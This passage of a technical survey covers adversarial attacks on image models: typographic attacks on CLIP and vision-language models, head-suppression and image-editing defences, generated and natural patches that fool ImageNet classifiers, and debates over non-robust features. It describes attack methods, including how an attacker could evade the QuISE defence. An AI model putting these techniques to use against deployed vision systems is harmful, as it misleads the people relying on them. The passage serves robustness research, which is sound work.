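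The vision-language models in the table date from 2024 and 2025, and their makers have since released much stronger ones. Even for models of that period, sticky notes were becoming too easy a test. Lu, Yin and Huang found that GPT-4.1-mini was wrong on only 0.9% of the handwritten notes, but on 45.2% of a harder collection in which a vision-language model had written misleading text to suit each picture. Some of those errors would have happened without the text. In a smaller sample drawn from three collections, two open models averaged 88.9% accuracy on the clean pictures and 57.1% on the attacked ones.

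### Switching off the heads that carry text

*Dyslexify* removes CLIP's sensitivity to text by disabling a small part of the image encoder. It works on vision transformers, which represent each tile of the picture as a list of numbers called a token. An extra token, the class token, collects the summary that CLIP compares with captions. In every layer, several attention heads each add a weighted average of the tokens to the class token. A head that puts most of its weight on tiles containing writing mostly passes on information about the writing.

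Hufe and colleagues found that information about words enters the class token abruptly, in the second half of the network. They then looked for the heads responsible:

1. Add text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs, where it covers the two lowest rows of tiles.
2. For each head, calculate the share of the class token's attention to the picture that falls on those rows. In a grid of 14 by 14 tiles, a head that attended evenly would score 2/14, or 0.14.
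3. Rank the heads by this score and try switching them off one by one, starting with the highest.
4. Keep a head switched off if this raises accuracy on pictures with misleading text. Otherwise switch it back on.
5. Stop when accuracy on clean pictures would fall by a percentage point or more, or after ten failures in a row.

Switching off a head means setting its contribution to the class token to zero, which leaves the weights and the tile tokens unchanged. At most 10.1% of the heads in any model had to be switched off.

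Accuracy on RTA-100 rose by 12 to 17 percentage points for the five CLIP models tested, and accuracy on the two smaller collections rose by 9 to 31 points. Clean accuracy usually changed by less than one point, and the largest drop was 1.74 points, on a set of aircraft photographs. In a CLIP model for diagnosing skin lesions, misleading text had lowered accuracy by up to 22%, and switching off the heads raised it again by up to 19.3%.

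Even without a gradient to follow, an attacker can optimise a typographic attack against the defence by trying many words, fonts and positions and keeping whatever still works, much as Goh and colleagues searched the class names. Hufe and colleagues did not test an adaptive attack, arguing that typographic attacks can't be optimised this way because they have no gradient.

A more serious limit is that the defence protects only the class token. Models like LLaVA use the tile tokens, so the text can still reach the language model through them. Disabling these heads also makes a CLIP model a poor choice for any task that requires reading.

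### Finding the heads without labels

*Dyslexify* needs labelled pictures because it measures accuracy after each head. It also records where a head attends, but not what information the head passes on. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) addressed both problems in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*. For each head in the last fifth of the network, they trained a small network to rewrite the head's output in terms of many units, only a few of which are active at once. Each unit tends to stand for one recognisable thing.

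They then scored the units in two ways. One, the clarity score, is the average cosine similarity between all pairs of pictures that activate a unit. A unit for Siamese cats has a high score because its pictures look alike. Another unit had a low score because its pictures had nothing in common except similar lettering, such as "Tamron" and "Tabor". Heads whose units have unusually low scores are probably text heads.

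The second score measures whether writing is what activates a unit. Liu and colleagues add text at a known place and compute, for each tile j:

attribution(j) = aⱼ (gⱼ − b)

Here aⱼ is the attention the head gives the tile, gⱼ is how well the tile's content matches the unit, and b is the attention-weighted average of these matches. Suppose the head divides its attention equally between a tile with writing, where g is 6, and a tile with fur, where g is 2. Then b is 4, and the attributions are 0.5 × (6 − 4) = 1 for the writing and 0.5 × (2 − 4) = −1 for the fur. Negative values count as zero, so the writing gets all the attribution.

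Liu and colleagues change the attention heads selected by either score so that the class token attends only to itself instead of the picture. The table gives accuracies averaged over five CLIP models, with clean accuracy measured on 100 ImageNet classes.

| Defence | Clean pictures | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% |
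| *Dyslexify*, as Liu and colleagues ran it | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% |
| *Dyslexify*, as first published | 81.0% | 68.5% | 70.7% | 72.2% |
| Clarity score | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% |
| Text attribution score | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% |
| Clarity score, only when a head is unusually active | 81.4% | 67.7% | 76.8% | 68.4% |

The new method leads clearly on Disentangling and narrowly on RTA-100, but the published *Dyslexify* result is still the best on PAINT. The largest of the five models lost up to 2.9 points on clean pictures, more than the average loss.

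The version in the last row reduces that loss to 0.4 points. It measures the average size of each text head's output on ordinary pictures without text and suppresses the head only when its output is well above that level. If the average is 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, for example, an output of 3.1 is 2.2 standard deviations above it, so a threshold of 2 would suppress the head. This version gives up some protection. It also isn't fully label-free, because Liu and colleagues chose the threshold by measuring accuracy on attacked pictures.

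The trained units may not be necessary. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026), an earlier paper from the same group, scored random directions in each head's output instead. Its method took less than a minute per model and reached 71.7% on RTA-100, slightly above the later method. The group also disabled text heads in the image encoders of seven vision-language models (from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3 families). Accuracy on attacked questions rose by at most 1.7 points on average, so disabling text heads works for CLIP's class token but has so far done little for models that use all the tiles.

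### Replacing the words in the picture

*QuISE* edits the picture rather than the model, so it also works with commercial models whose internals are secret. Lu, Yin and Huang first tested what makes the attack text effective. Blurring it, rotating it or changing its font raised average accuracy from 57.1% to only 64.6%. Removing or changing its meaning raised accuracy to 86.6%, close to the 88.9% for clean pictures. The best replacements were words unrelated to the question or the picture.

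The defence doesn't know whether a picture has been attacked, so it treats every picture in the same way:

1. The model lists the text it can read, and a separate text-recognition program locates it.
2. The model selects the text that might affect its answer to the question.
3. For each selected piece, the model approves two replacements that have nothing to do with the question or the picture.
4. An editing program makes two new pictures, one with each set of replacements.
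5. The model answers the question for both. If the two answers agree, that is the final answer. If not, the answer to the original picture stands.

For a picture of a clock with a note that reads "taxi", the model should answer "clock" for both edited pictures. If the question is what a road sign says, the two edited signs have different text, so the model's answers disagree and it keeps its original answer.

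| Model | Accuracy under attack | After first looking for suspicious text | With *QuISE* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.8% | 52.0% | 78.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 43.8% | 46.2% | 73.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 33.2% | 45.2% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7% | 71.9% | 85.8% |

*QuISE* corrected 68% to 75% of the errors that the text caused, and turned at most about 1% of the correct answers into wrong ones. But these attacks were not designed to defeat it. An attacker who knew about the defence could look for lettering that the model reads but the text-recognition program fails to locate. *QuISE* would then keep the original, wrong answer.

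On three sets of clean pictures where the question didn't depend on text, the defence turned none of 9,006 answers from right to wrong. On questions that require reading, however, Qwen2.5-VL's performance fell to 80% of its normal level, presumably because the model sometimes makes the same wrong guess for both edited pictures. It fell to 40% when the defence accepted the answer to a single edited picture instead of comparing two answers. Requiring the answers to three edited pictures to agree preserved 83%, but it corrected slightly fewer of the attacks and needed another query to the model.

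## A traffic light on a bee: generated features that a person can read

A typographic attack works only on a model that can read text in images. To fool an ordinary ImageNet classifier, a person has to find out which objects it confuses. Carter and colleagues did this by studying a map of the network's features. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues instead used an optimisation procedure to generate patches that show recognisable things. They looked for what the patches had in common, then pasted photographs of similar things into other pictures. In one case, a traffic light pasted onto a picture of a bee made ResNet-50 classify the picture as "fly".

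The paper compares its patches to the eyespots that stun a ringlet butterfly's predators. Eyespots work on many observers and against many backgrounds, and they are easy to describe. A dense texture of calculated pixels can also work in many settings, but it is hard to describe or to imitate with a real object.

### Optimising inside an image generator

The attack uses BigGAN, a generator that turns a class and a list of random numbers into a realistic picture. Its layers build the picture in stages, each passing a grid of activations to the next. The attack adds a change δ to the activations at one stage without changing the generator's weights. The remaining stages turn the altered activations into pixels, so the change tends to appear as a shape, colour or texture like those the generator learned to produce.

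Backpropagation computes the gradient for δ by going back through the classifier and then through the generator. Suppose that raising one internal value by one unit would brighten one pixel by 0.5 and darken another by 0.2, and that the slopes of the "fly" logit for these pixels are 2 and −1. The slope for the internal value is then 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−0.2) = 1.2. Unlike a pixel-level attack, this attack can only change the two pixels together, along with every other pixel that the internal value affects.

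The procedure looks for the δ that minimises this expression:

E[ L(C(A(x, δ, t, l)), y*) + R(A(x, δ, t, l)) ]

The first part is the toaster sticker's objective with its sign reversed. L is minus the log probability of the target class y*, averaged over random photographs x, transformations t and locations l. A builds the finished picture, and C is the classifier under attack. The new part is R, which penalises patches that a person would find hard to interpret or that simply show the target:

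R = λ₁·TV + λ₂·F(P) + λ₃·H(C′(P)) − λ₄·L(C′(P), y*)

P is the patch on its own, resized to fill a whole picture, and each λ sets the weight of its term. C′ is a classifier that judges the patch. For this job Casper and colleagues used versions of ResNet-50 trained to resist faint attacks, because the resulting patches were easier to interpret. The four terms work as follows:

- TV, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels with values of 0.2, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8 scores 1.8, while 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8 scores only 0.6. The term therefore favours smooth areas over fine speckle.
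- F(P) is large when BigGAN's discriminator, a network that learned to tell generated pictures from photographs, classifies the patch as fake. This term favours realism.
- H is the entropy of the probabilities from C′, a measure of how widely they are spread. An even spread over 1,000 classes has an entropy of 6.91. If one class has 90% and the others share the rest evenly, the entropy is 1.02. Reducing H makes the patch look clearly like something.
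- The last term is the loss for the target class, with a minus sign. It rewards patches that C′ does *not* recognise as the target.

Without the last term, the optimisation could satisfy the third by drawing the target, because a patch showing a perfect fly would have a very low entropy. Together, the two terms favour a patch that looks like some other class, and the optimisation determines which one. Casper and colleagues call such a patch disguised. They intend the disguise to show people which realistic features could cause a mistake, not to fool them.

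The disguises are imperfect. One patch with the target "pufferfish" clearly shows a crane (the bird), but its colours and markings resemble a pufferfish's. The classifier labels the patch a crane when it fills the picture. When the patch is small, the bird's finer details may be less prominent and its markings more so. Casper and colleagues suspect that the optimisation exploits this effect.

### Patches, regions and cut-outs

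They tried three ways of putting a generated feature into a picture. One was a patch attack, in which the generator drew a square and they pasted it into a photograph at a random location. During optimisation they varied the patch's colours, blur, noise, rotation and perspective.

A region attack starts from a generated picture instead of a photograph. It replaces a square block of activations at one stage of the generator, at a fixed position and across all the feature maps. The later stages then generate the whole picture from the changed activations, so the new feature can blend into its surroundings without the hard edges of a pasted square. An additional penalty keeps the result close to the original picture.

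A generalised patch is made from the result of a region attack and can be placed anywhere in another picture, like a sticker. The procedure subtracts the original picture from the altered one, smooths the differences and keeps the 10% of pixels that changed most. These pixels form a cut-out that can be any shape. Casper and colleagues found that ordinary square patches were generally the most successful of the three kinds of attack.

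### Seven ways to make a patch

Casper and colleagues compared seven variants of the method on a ResNet-50 to find out which parts matter. Each patch covered one sixteenth of the image and had a randomly chosen target class.

| Variant | Image generator | Realism term | Entropy term | Term against the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Without generator | no | yes | yes | yes |
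| Without realism term | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Without entropy term | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Without term against the target | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Generator only | yes | no | no | no |
| Pixel-level patch | no | no | no | no |

All seven variants kept the smoothness penalty and the random transformations, and started from an image produced by the generator. For each variant, the team made patches until it had 250 that the ResNet-50 did not classify as the target class when given the patch alone. The team then pasted each patch into 100 photographs and averaged the confidence in the target class.

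The pixel-level variant was the least effective attack. Results varied widely within every variant, largely because some classes are easier to target than others. As a baseline, photographs of the target class shrunk to patch size gave an average confidence of 0.0024, and squares cut from the middle of such photographs gave 0.0018. An even split over 1,000 classes would give 0.001, so an ordinary picture of the target in this small area had almost no effect.

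Two differences may explain why these results seem to contradict the high success rates of earlier pixel-level patches. The results here are average confidence rather than success rates, and the pixel-level variant differs from the earlier attacks in ways that probably weaken it.

One factor is the smoothness penalty, which does not appear in the toaster sticker's objective. It discourages the dense textures that pixel-level patches often have. Pictures from a generator are already fairly smooth, so it probably weakens them less. Another factor is the starting point. Some of the finished pixel-level patches still looked like a generated picture with a veneer over it, so the optimisation had not moved far from where it began. In a later test, Casper, Li and colleagues started their pixel-level patches from random values.

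The rule for keeping patches may matter as much as either. Karmon and colleagues found the rough shape of the target in many of their pixel-level patches, and such a patch could fail the disguise test however well it attacks. Suppose a team makes 400 patches. The 150 that resemble the target average 0.8, and the other 250 average 0.3. The average over all 400 is 0.49, but the team would report 0.3 because it discards the 150. The same rule applied to every variant, but it probably lowered the reported results most for variants whose objective did nothing to discourage resemblance to the target.

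The comparison therefore shows that a generator helps when a patch must also be smooth and not look like its target, but not that pixel-level patches are weak without these constraints.

Casper and colleagues also tested which variants produced realistic pictures. As a substitute for human judges, they measured how confident another classifier, Inception v3, was in the class that each patch appeared to show. The full method and the variant without the realism term scored highest. By this measure the discriminator added little, although the full method's disguises looked best to the team.

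### On paper and on an unfamiliar network

For a physical test, the team made 100 more patches with the full method and printed the ten with the highest average confidence. They photographed each beside nine objects: a backpack, a banana, a bath towel, a lemon, jeans, a spatula, sunglasses, toilet tissue and a toaster. ResNet-50 recognised all nine objects when there was no patch.

Across the 90 photographs, the average confidence in the target was 0.312, with a standard deviation of 0.318. Confidence can't fall below zero, so a spread this large means the patches worked very well in some photographs and hardly at all in others. The patches lost less than half of their digital effect, compared with three-quarters for the printed patches used against object detectors, although the tasks were different.

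These results are for the best tenth of the patches, so a typical patch would probably do worse. The 90 photographs also share ten patches and nine objects, so they are not independent tests. Two or three exceptionally good patches could account for much of the average.

The patches worked less well on a network that had not been used to optimise them. Casper and colleagues optimised 64 patches and cut-outs on an ensemble that included AlexNet, VGG19, a vision transformer and two networks trained to resist attacks, then tested them on ResNet-50. Many failed, but for a sizeable fraction, ResNet-50's average confidence in the target class was above 0.1. This is far above the baseline of 0.0024 but too low for the target to be the network's usual answer.

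### From coloured circles to a traffic light

Casper and colleagues then used the patches to design attacks by hand. They dropped the disguise terms and made class-universal patches, optimised on pictures of a single source class. A person looked for a common theme in the patches for a given source and target class, chose photographs that matched it, and pasted them into pictures of the source class.

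The patches that made the model classify bees as flies showed coloured circles, which gave the team the idea of using a traffic light. A pixel-level patch for the same two classes showed fine patterns with no coherent object, which would have given a person few ideas for an attack. In one picture, ResNet-50 was 55% confident in "bee" before the team pasted in the traffic light and 97% confident in "fly" afterwards. Similarly, blue in the patches for elephants led to an attack in which a blue object makes the model classify an Indian elephant as an African one.

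Few people would guess either object by thinking about flies or African elephants. Casper and colleagues checked whether a simpler tool would have led them to these objects. Without using a source photograph, they optimised whole pictures to raise the logit of a single class. The pictures for "fly" contained little that resembled a traffic light, and those for "African elephant" were no bluer than those for "Indian elephant".

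The likely reason is that bees and flies share many features, such as wings. A picture optimised for "fly" alone will be full of these shared features, but they do little to change the model's answer from "bee" to "fly", because a photograph of a bee already contains them. A patch optimised on photographs of bees has to add whatever makes that change. When the team used traffic lights as the source class and flies as the target, the patches looked different.

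The reverse case also shows that a theme in the patches does not guarantee a working attack. The team pasted bees into pictures of traffic lights to make the model classify them as "fly", but did not claim that the results were real errors. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell later ran an automated search that found working photographs for the other three attacks, and they describe the traffic-light pictures as unsuccessful.

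The picture of the bee shows that a person can read a generated patch well enough to find an ordinary object that changes the network's answer, but not how often that object works. The team limited itself to ten candidate photographs for each attack, except for traffic lights and flies, tested on 50 pictures of the source class, and showed the six in which confidence in the target rose most. Those six are 12% of the 50, so the published examples would look the same whether the traffic light fooled the network on 12% of bees or on nearly all of them.

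Trying ten candidates also makes a lucky result more likely. If a pasted photograph changes the answer on only 5% of pictures, it has about a 4% chance of working on at least six out of 50. With ten such photographs, the chance that at least one does so is 32%, assuming their results are independent. The bee was also an easy subject, since the network's initial confidence in that label was only 55%.

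The example also doesn't establish which feature of the traffic light matters. The three lamps, the bright colours, the dark case or the covering of part of the bee could be responsible. A control with three grey circles in a dark box would test whether the colours matter, and a plain dark box would test whether the circles do.

### Seen features or hidden ones?

The network may not be responding to the coloured circles, and Casper and colleagues ask whether their patches instead work through "hidden motifs". The best evidence that such patterns exist comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), which studied faint changes to whole images.

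They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. For two classes, with labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[ y·f(x) ] ≥ ρ, with ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if this still holds after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ:

E[ min over δ of y·f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, with γ > 0

Suppose one feature is always +1 or −1 and agrees with the label on 80% of images, so its usefulness is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. An attacker's faint change to the image can lower that by only 0.1, to 0.5. A second feature agrees with the label on 90% of images, so its usefulness is 0.8, but a faint change can lower that by 2, to −1.2. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it favours the second feature even though an attacker can reverse it. Ilyas and colleagues call features like the second one non-robust.

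Their main experiment tested whether real photographs contain such features:

1. Take a training picture, such as a dog, and add a faint change that makes an ordinary network answer "cat".
2. Label the altered picture "cat", though to a person it still shows a dog.
3. Do this for the whole training set, and train a new network on the result.
4. Test the new network on ordinary, unaltered photographs.

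Every label in this training set looks wrong to a person. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small pictures, the new network was still right 63.3% of the time when the target classes were random, and 43.7% of the time when every class had one fixed target, such as "cat" for all dogs. The second result is more striking because a network that relied on what people see would have learned to call dogs cats and scored close to zero. The faint changes must have contained patterns that also help to classify real photographs.

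The attack also added weak traces of robust features, which faint changes can't reverse, and this is a simpler explanation for part of the first result. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) trained a linear classifier on the same altered pictures using only robust features, and it scored 23.5% on ordinary photographs, where guessing gives 10%. With fixed targets, the same classifier scored 6.81%, which is no better than guessing, so these traces don't explain the 43.7%.

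Not every attack exploits such patterns, however. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, searched for changes that fool one network f while ten others, trained in the same way from different random starting weights, keep giving the right answer:

L(f, x, y*) + average of L(fᵢ, x, y)

The first term pushes f towards the target class y*, and the second holds the other networks fᵢ to the true class y. The resulting changes exploited quirks of f. They fooled f 98.6% of the time but made a newly trained network give the target answer only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary faint attacks. A network trained on pictures altered this way scored 2.5% on ordinary photographs, so it had learned nothing about real pictures from the changes.

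In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. They meant that fixing the quirks of individual networks would not be enough. Nakkiran also had to add a term to the attack to remove the useful features, which suggests that ordinary attacks find them by default.

How common each cause is depends on the strength of the attack. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) trained four copies of a network from different starting weights. They measured how much an attack on the original changed the copies' average output, then divided this by the typical difference between clean pictures of the two classes. A value near 0 means the attack barely affected the copies, so it relied on a quirk of the original network. On CIFAR-10, 39.6% of successful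 attacks scored below 0.1 when each pixel value could change by up to 3/255, but only 0.2% did when it could change by up to 8/255.

Crawford and colleagues also found that attacks that rely on quirks usually fail when the picture is altered slightly. After random flips, crops, slight rotations and colour changes, ordinary attacks still produced the target class 95.1% of the time, whereas with attacks designed not to transfer, the network went back to the original class 85.7% of the time.

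This is relevant to patches, although all of these experiments used faint changes. A patch can replace its pixels completely, and Casper and colleagues optimised theirs under rotation, blur and changes of colour. Both conditions should favour patterns that the network learned from its training data over quirks. But a pattern learned from data may still be invisible to people, as the mislabelled pictures show. The success of the printed patches doesn't prove that people can see the pattern that fools the network, because a hidden pattern that survives blur and rotation during optimisation might also survive printing.

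A meaningful appearance doesn't rule out patterns that people don't see, either. Ilyas and colleagues built another training set meant to contain only robust features, by optimising each picture to match the features of a network trained to resist attacks. These pictures look like their classes to people. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, a network trained on such pictures kept 42.2% accuracy against changes of 3/255 but only 2.0% against 8/255, compared with 61.6% for a network trained directly to resist attacks. Most of the successful attacks at 8/255 again exploited non-robust features, which the network had learned from pictures that looked right to people.

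Researchers disagree about what to call these patterns. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested them with four training methods, three of which don't use labels. For each method, they compared the accuracy from robust or non-robust features with the accuracy from ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures. With the least favourable method, robust features kept 79.1% of that accuracy and non-robust features 30.7%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are more like shortcuts for one training method than real features. The name makes little difference to an attack on a classifier like ResNet-50, because the classifier learned from labels and the shortcuts work for that kind of training.

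Visible and hidden features may also be less distinct than the argument assumes. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some non-robust features respond to small patterns that look meaningless alone but are linked to visible ones. In the bee's case, the network might respond to a fine texture at the edge of a coloured lamp. A person who answered "coloured circles" would then be roughly right about which objects will work, but for the wrong reason.

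Pasting in a photo of a real traffic light avoids part of the problem, because nobody optimised its pixels to fool this network. The photo may still contain faint patterns that the network uses, but only those that come with a photo of a traffic light. If the pasted photo fools the network on many bee images, the person's description is good enough to predict the network's errors.

The generated patch might still combine the circles with something else, which one could test by editing it. Suppose the original patch gives an average confidence in "fly" of 0.80, a plain drawing of the same circles gives 0.25, and the patch with its circles painted grey gives 0.70. The circles would then have some effect of their own, but most of the patch's effect would come from elsewhere. If painting the circles grey instead cut the confidence to 0.05, they would be essential to the patch.

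## Automated search for natural images that work as patches

A person found the traffic light by looking through generated patches for a common theme and then trying photographs that matched it. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell automated both steps with SNAFUE (Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings). Given a source class and a target class, SNAFUE returns ten natural patches. It found the cat images that make a classifier label photocopiers as printers.

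### From generated patches to photographs

The network under attack was a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. For each pair of classes, the search has six steps:

1. Optimise 30 feature-level patches with an image generator, so that pictures of the source class are classified as the target class, and keep the ten strongest.
2. Run each of the ten through the network on its own and record the 512 averages that the final layer uses to compute the class scores. Such a list is an embedding.
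3. Record the embeddings of 265,457 natural images in the same way. These are the same for every attack, so this step happens only once.
4. Compute the cosine similarity between each natural image's embedding and each generated patch's.
5. Discard any natural image for which the target is among the network's top ten answers, and keep the 300 most similar of the rest.
6. Paste each of the 300 at random positions into 50 photographs of the source class, and keep the ten that raise the confidence in the target most.

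(The five image collections that Casper and colleagues list add up to 245,457, not 265,457. The difference hardly affects the argument.)

The method weights the generated patches' embeddings in two ways before step 4. One gives each of the 512 features a weight of 1 minus its coefficient of variation (its standard deviation across the ten patches divided by its mean), or zero if the result is negative. A feature with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.75, while one with the same mean and a standard deviation of 3 gets 0. This favours features that all ten patches share, which are most likely to explain why the patches work.

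The method also multiplies each patch's embedding by a score from 0 to 1 that measures how well the patch fooled the network. Casper and colleagues meant this to give stronger patches more influence. Taken literally, this scaling has almost no effect, because cosine similarity ignores a vector's magnitude. It only removes the weakest patch, whose score is 0.

For the same reason, the ranking does not account for how strongly a natural image activates the shared features. A photograph that activates the right features in the right proportions, but only a fifth as strongly, still gets a perfect similarity of 1. It will have much less effect than the generated patch when it covers only part of a picture. The patches here measured 100 by 100 pixels in images of 256 by 256, or 15% of the area. Step 6 is therefore essential, because it is the only step that measures the effect of a natural image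 placed inside another picture.

### The cost of searching

Testing all 265,457 natural images on 50 photographs would take about 13.3 million insertions for a single pair of classes. SNAFUE tests only 300 images, which takes 15,000 insertions. It also has to optimise 30 generated patches, with 64 batches of 32 insertions for each, which adds 61,440 insertions. The ten patches it keeps account for 20,480 of these.

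The total is 76,440 insertions per pair, about 1/174 of the exhaustive search. For 5,000 pairs, that is 382 million insertions instead of 66 billion. Computing time falls by a smaller factor, because each insertion during optimisation also requires gradients through the classifier and the generator.

Casper and colleagues looked for ways to further reduce the number of insertions, using 100 random pairs of classes. Testing more than 300 natural images gave better patches, but varying the number of generated patches from 4 to 64 made little difference. Using only four would reduce the total to 23,192 insertions. They think the generated patches for a pair are largely redundant. If the patches all exploit the same weakness, the search may miss others.

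### Similar and dissimilar classes

The team first tested SNAFUE by trying to reproduce all nine successful copy/paste attacks on ImageNet classifiers that it knew of, three each from the activation atlas, the MILAN descriptions and the feature-level patches. SNAFUE found working natural patches for all nine. Most showed features like those people had chosen, and some showed features people had missed.

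This is good evidence that the search can replace the person who picks the photographs. But the earlier researchers had already found which classes were vulnerable, and SNAFUE started from their pairs. For the three MILAN attacks, it also had to fool the network on only one photograph, as in the original study.

The team also ran a broader test without such hints. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, they took the five other classes that received the most confidence from the network on photographs of that class. This produced 5,000 pairs of similar classes and 50,000 natural patches. As before, the success rate is how often the network chose the target with the patch minus how often it did so without the patch.

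| Patches | Number | Success rate of at least 50% |
|---|---|---|
| All natural patches, similar classes | 50,000 | 3,451 (6.9%) |
| Best natural patch for each pair, similar classes | 5,000 | 963 (19.3%) |
| All natural patches, clothing to traffic | 1,000 | 1 (0.1%) |

The 3,451 successful patches come from the 963 pairs with at least one success, an average of 3.6 per pair. If every patch had been equally likely to succeed, about 51% of all pairs would have had a successful patch, not 19%. Some pairs of classes are therefore much more vulnerable than others, although the ten patches for a pair also tend to resemble each other, so they often succeed or fail together.

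In all but one of the 5,000 pairs, at least one natural patch fooled the network on at least one photograph. Each pair had 500 combinations of patch and photograph, so this result doesn't show that the patches work often. Even if each combination had only an independent 1% chance of working, 99.3% of pairs would have at least one success.

The success rates are probably a little too high as well. ImageNet's validation set has only 50 photographs of each class, so the team apparently scored the patches on the same photographs it had used to select them. With 50 photographs, a patch with a true success rate of 45% has more than a one in four chance of scoring 50% or higher, and the selection favours patches whose scores are high by chance.

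For dissimilar classes, the team tried to make the network label clothing as something from traffic. It chose this case because a car's vision system might fail to detect a pedestrian. The team paired ten kinds of clothing, such as jeans and trench coats, with ten traffic classes, such as fire engines and street signs, for a total of 100 pairs. The generated patches usually worked on more than half of the photographs, but only one of the 1,000 natural patches reached that level. Of the natural patches, 54% worked on at least one photograph.

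The network, patch size and selection procedure were the same as for the similar classes, so the lower success rate is strong evidence that similarity matters. This fits the earlier whale and shark calculation, in which an ordinary object provides enough evidence to close a small gap between two classes but not a large one. Casper and colleagues leave open whether the lower rate is due to the search or to a limit of copy/paste attacks in general. Testing all 265,457 natural images on a few of these pairs would help to settle this, because if none worked, the search could hardly have done better.

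### Pieces of the target class worked more often

As a control, the team cut patches from the middle of photographs of the target class, pasted them into the source photographs and kept the same proportion of top performers as before. Of the patches they kept, 10.4% had a success rate of at least 50%, compared with 6.9% of the patches that SNAFUE found.

The control patches have an advantage because they show the target, so the network is hardly making a mistake when they succeed. SNAFUE could not use such pictures, because step 5 removes any that the network associates with the target. Its patches still succeeded two-thirds as often, which suggests that the network treats some other things as evidence for the target class.

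But some of the 3,451 successful patches show unsurprising failures. The filter relies on the network to recognise what a picture shows, and it lets through some pictures that a person would link to the target. For example, SNAFUE made the network label hippopotamuses as Indian elephants by pasting in African elephants. Casper and colleagues describe this as a way their method can fail but do not say how many of the successful patches it affects.

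The control also doesn't show how much the embeddings contribute. To measure that, the team could have taken 300 random natural images for each pair, applied the same filter and kept the best ten. Almost any picture can cover part of the object, which may be enough to change the model's answer when two classes are so similar. Four generated patches work as well as 64, which could mean that the patches are redundant, as the team believes, but could also mean that the search succeeds mostly because of the final selection.

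A success rate of 10.4% for pieces of the target may seem to conflict with the earlier study of feature-level patches. There, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues found that such pieces had almost no effect. The two tests differed in nearly every respect:

| | Feature-level study | SNAFUE control |
|---|---|---|
| Target class | random | among the five most confused with the source |
| Source photographs | any class | one class at a time |
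| Network | ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 |
| Share of image covered | 6.25% | 15% |
| Selection | none | best patches, 1 in 30 |
| Measure | mean confidence in the target | share of patches that worked at least half the time |
| Result | 0.0018 | 10.4% |

Selection alone could account for much of the difference. Keeping the best ten of every 300 patches can multiply the share of successful ones by up to 30, so a share of 10.4% after selection could come from as little as 0.35% before it. An average confidence of 0.0018 is compatible with that many strong patches, since the average would be 0.0018 if 0.36% of patches had a confidence of 0.5 and the rest had zero.

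The real distribution is unlikely to be so extreme, and the similar classes and larger patches probably helped too. The two results are compatible, but only the later one is a suitable baseline for SNAFUE. Comparing 6.9% with the near-zero figure would make it look more impressive than it is.

### Habits of the dataset and confusions in the representation

Casper and colleagues sort the failures they found into two kinds, similar to the noodles and baseball examples in the activation atlas. In a later paper, Casper, Li and colleagues call these two kinds dataset bias and misgeneralisation.

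| What the patches show | Effect on the network | Suggested kind |
|---|---|---|
| cats | envelopes become cartons | dataset bias |
| young children | bicycles built for two become tricycles | dataset bias |
| black and white birds | answers "killer whale" | misgeneralisation |
| parallel lines | answers "spatula" | misgeneralisation |
| red and orange cars | answers "fiddler crab" | misgeneralisation |

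Cats may appear with cartons in the training photographs, as noodles do with woks, because people photograph cats sitting in boxes. People don't usually photograph cars with fiddler crabs, so a likelier explanation for that link is that the network represents both partly as something red or orange with a certain shape.

The labels are plausible but untested, because Casper and colleagues don't report counting the cats in the training photographs. A count could also make the division less clear. Black and white birds and killer whales both appear against water, so some of the birds' effect might come from the background in their photographs. Pasting in only the bird, cut out along its outline, would rule that out.

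### What a person still has to do

SNAFUE returns ten pictures for each pair, and a person then names what they have in common. Casper and colleagues tried to automate this step too, using BLIP to caption each picture and ChatGPT (version 3.5) to summarise the ten captions. The summaries were right for the cats and the children. They mentioned birds but not their black and white colouring, and cars but not that they were red. ChatGPT found no common theme in the captions for the parallel lines. People did clearly better, though vision-language models have improved greatly since.

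A better caption would not solve every case. The patches meant to make the network misclassify a redbone as a vizsla, another dog breed, showed brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass. Each of these features appeared in several patches, so nobody could tell by looking which one mattered. To find out, someone would have to edit the patches, for example by replacing the grass, and test them again. The patches for the damselfly and dragonfly pair had no visible similarity.

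A person also has to decide whether a mistake is surprising, as with the elephants, and whether it matters in practice. The search can only find objects that appear in its collection of natural images.

### Sparse autoencoders as a source of features

Later researchers have found many more cues that a person can describe, often with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder, like the small networks that Liu and colleagues trained to find CLIP's text heads, rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few features:

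x = Σ aᵢvᵢ + b + e

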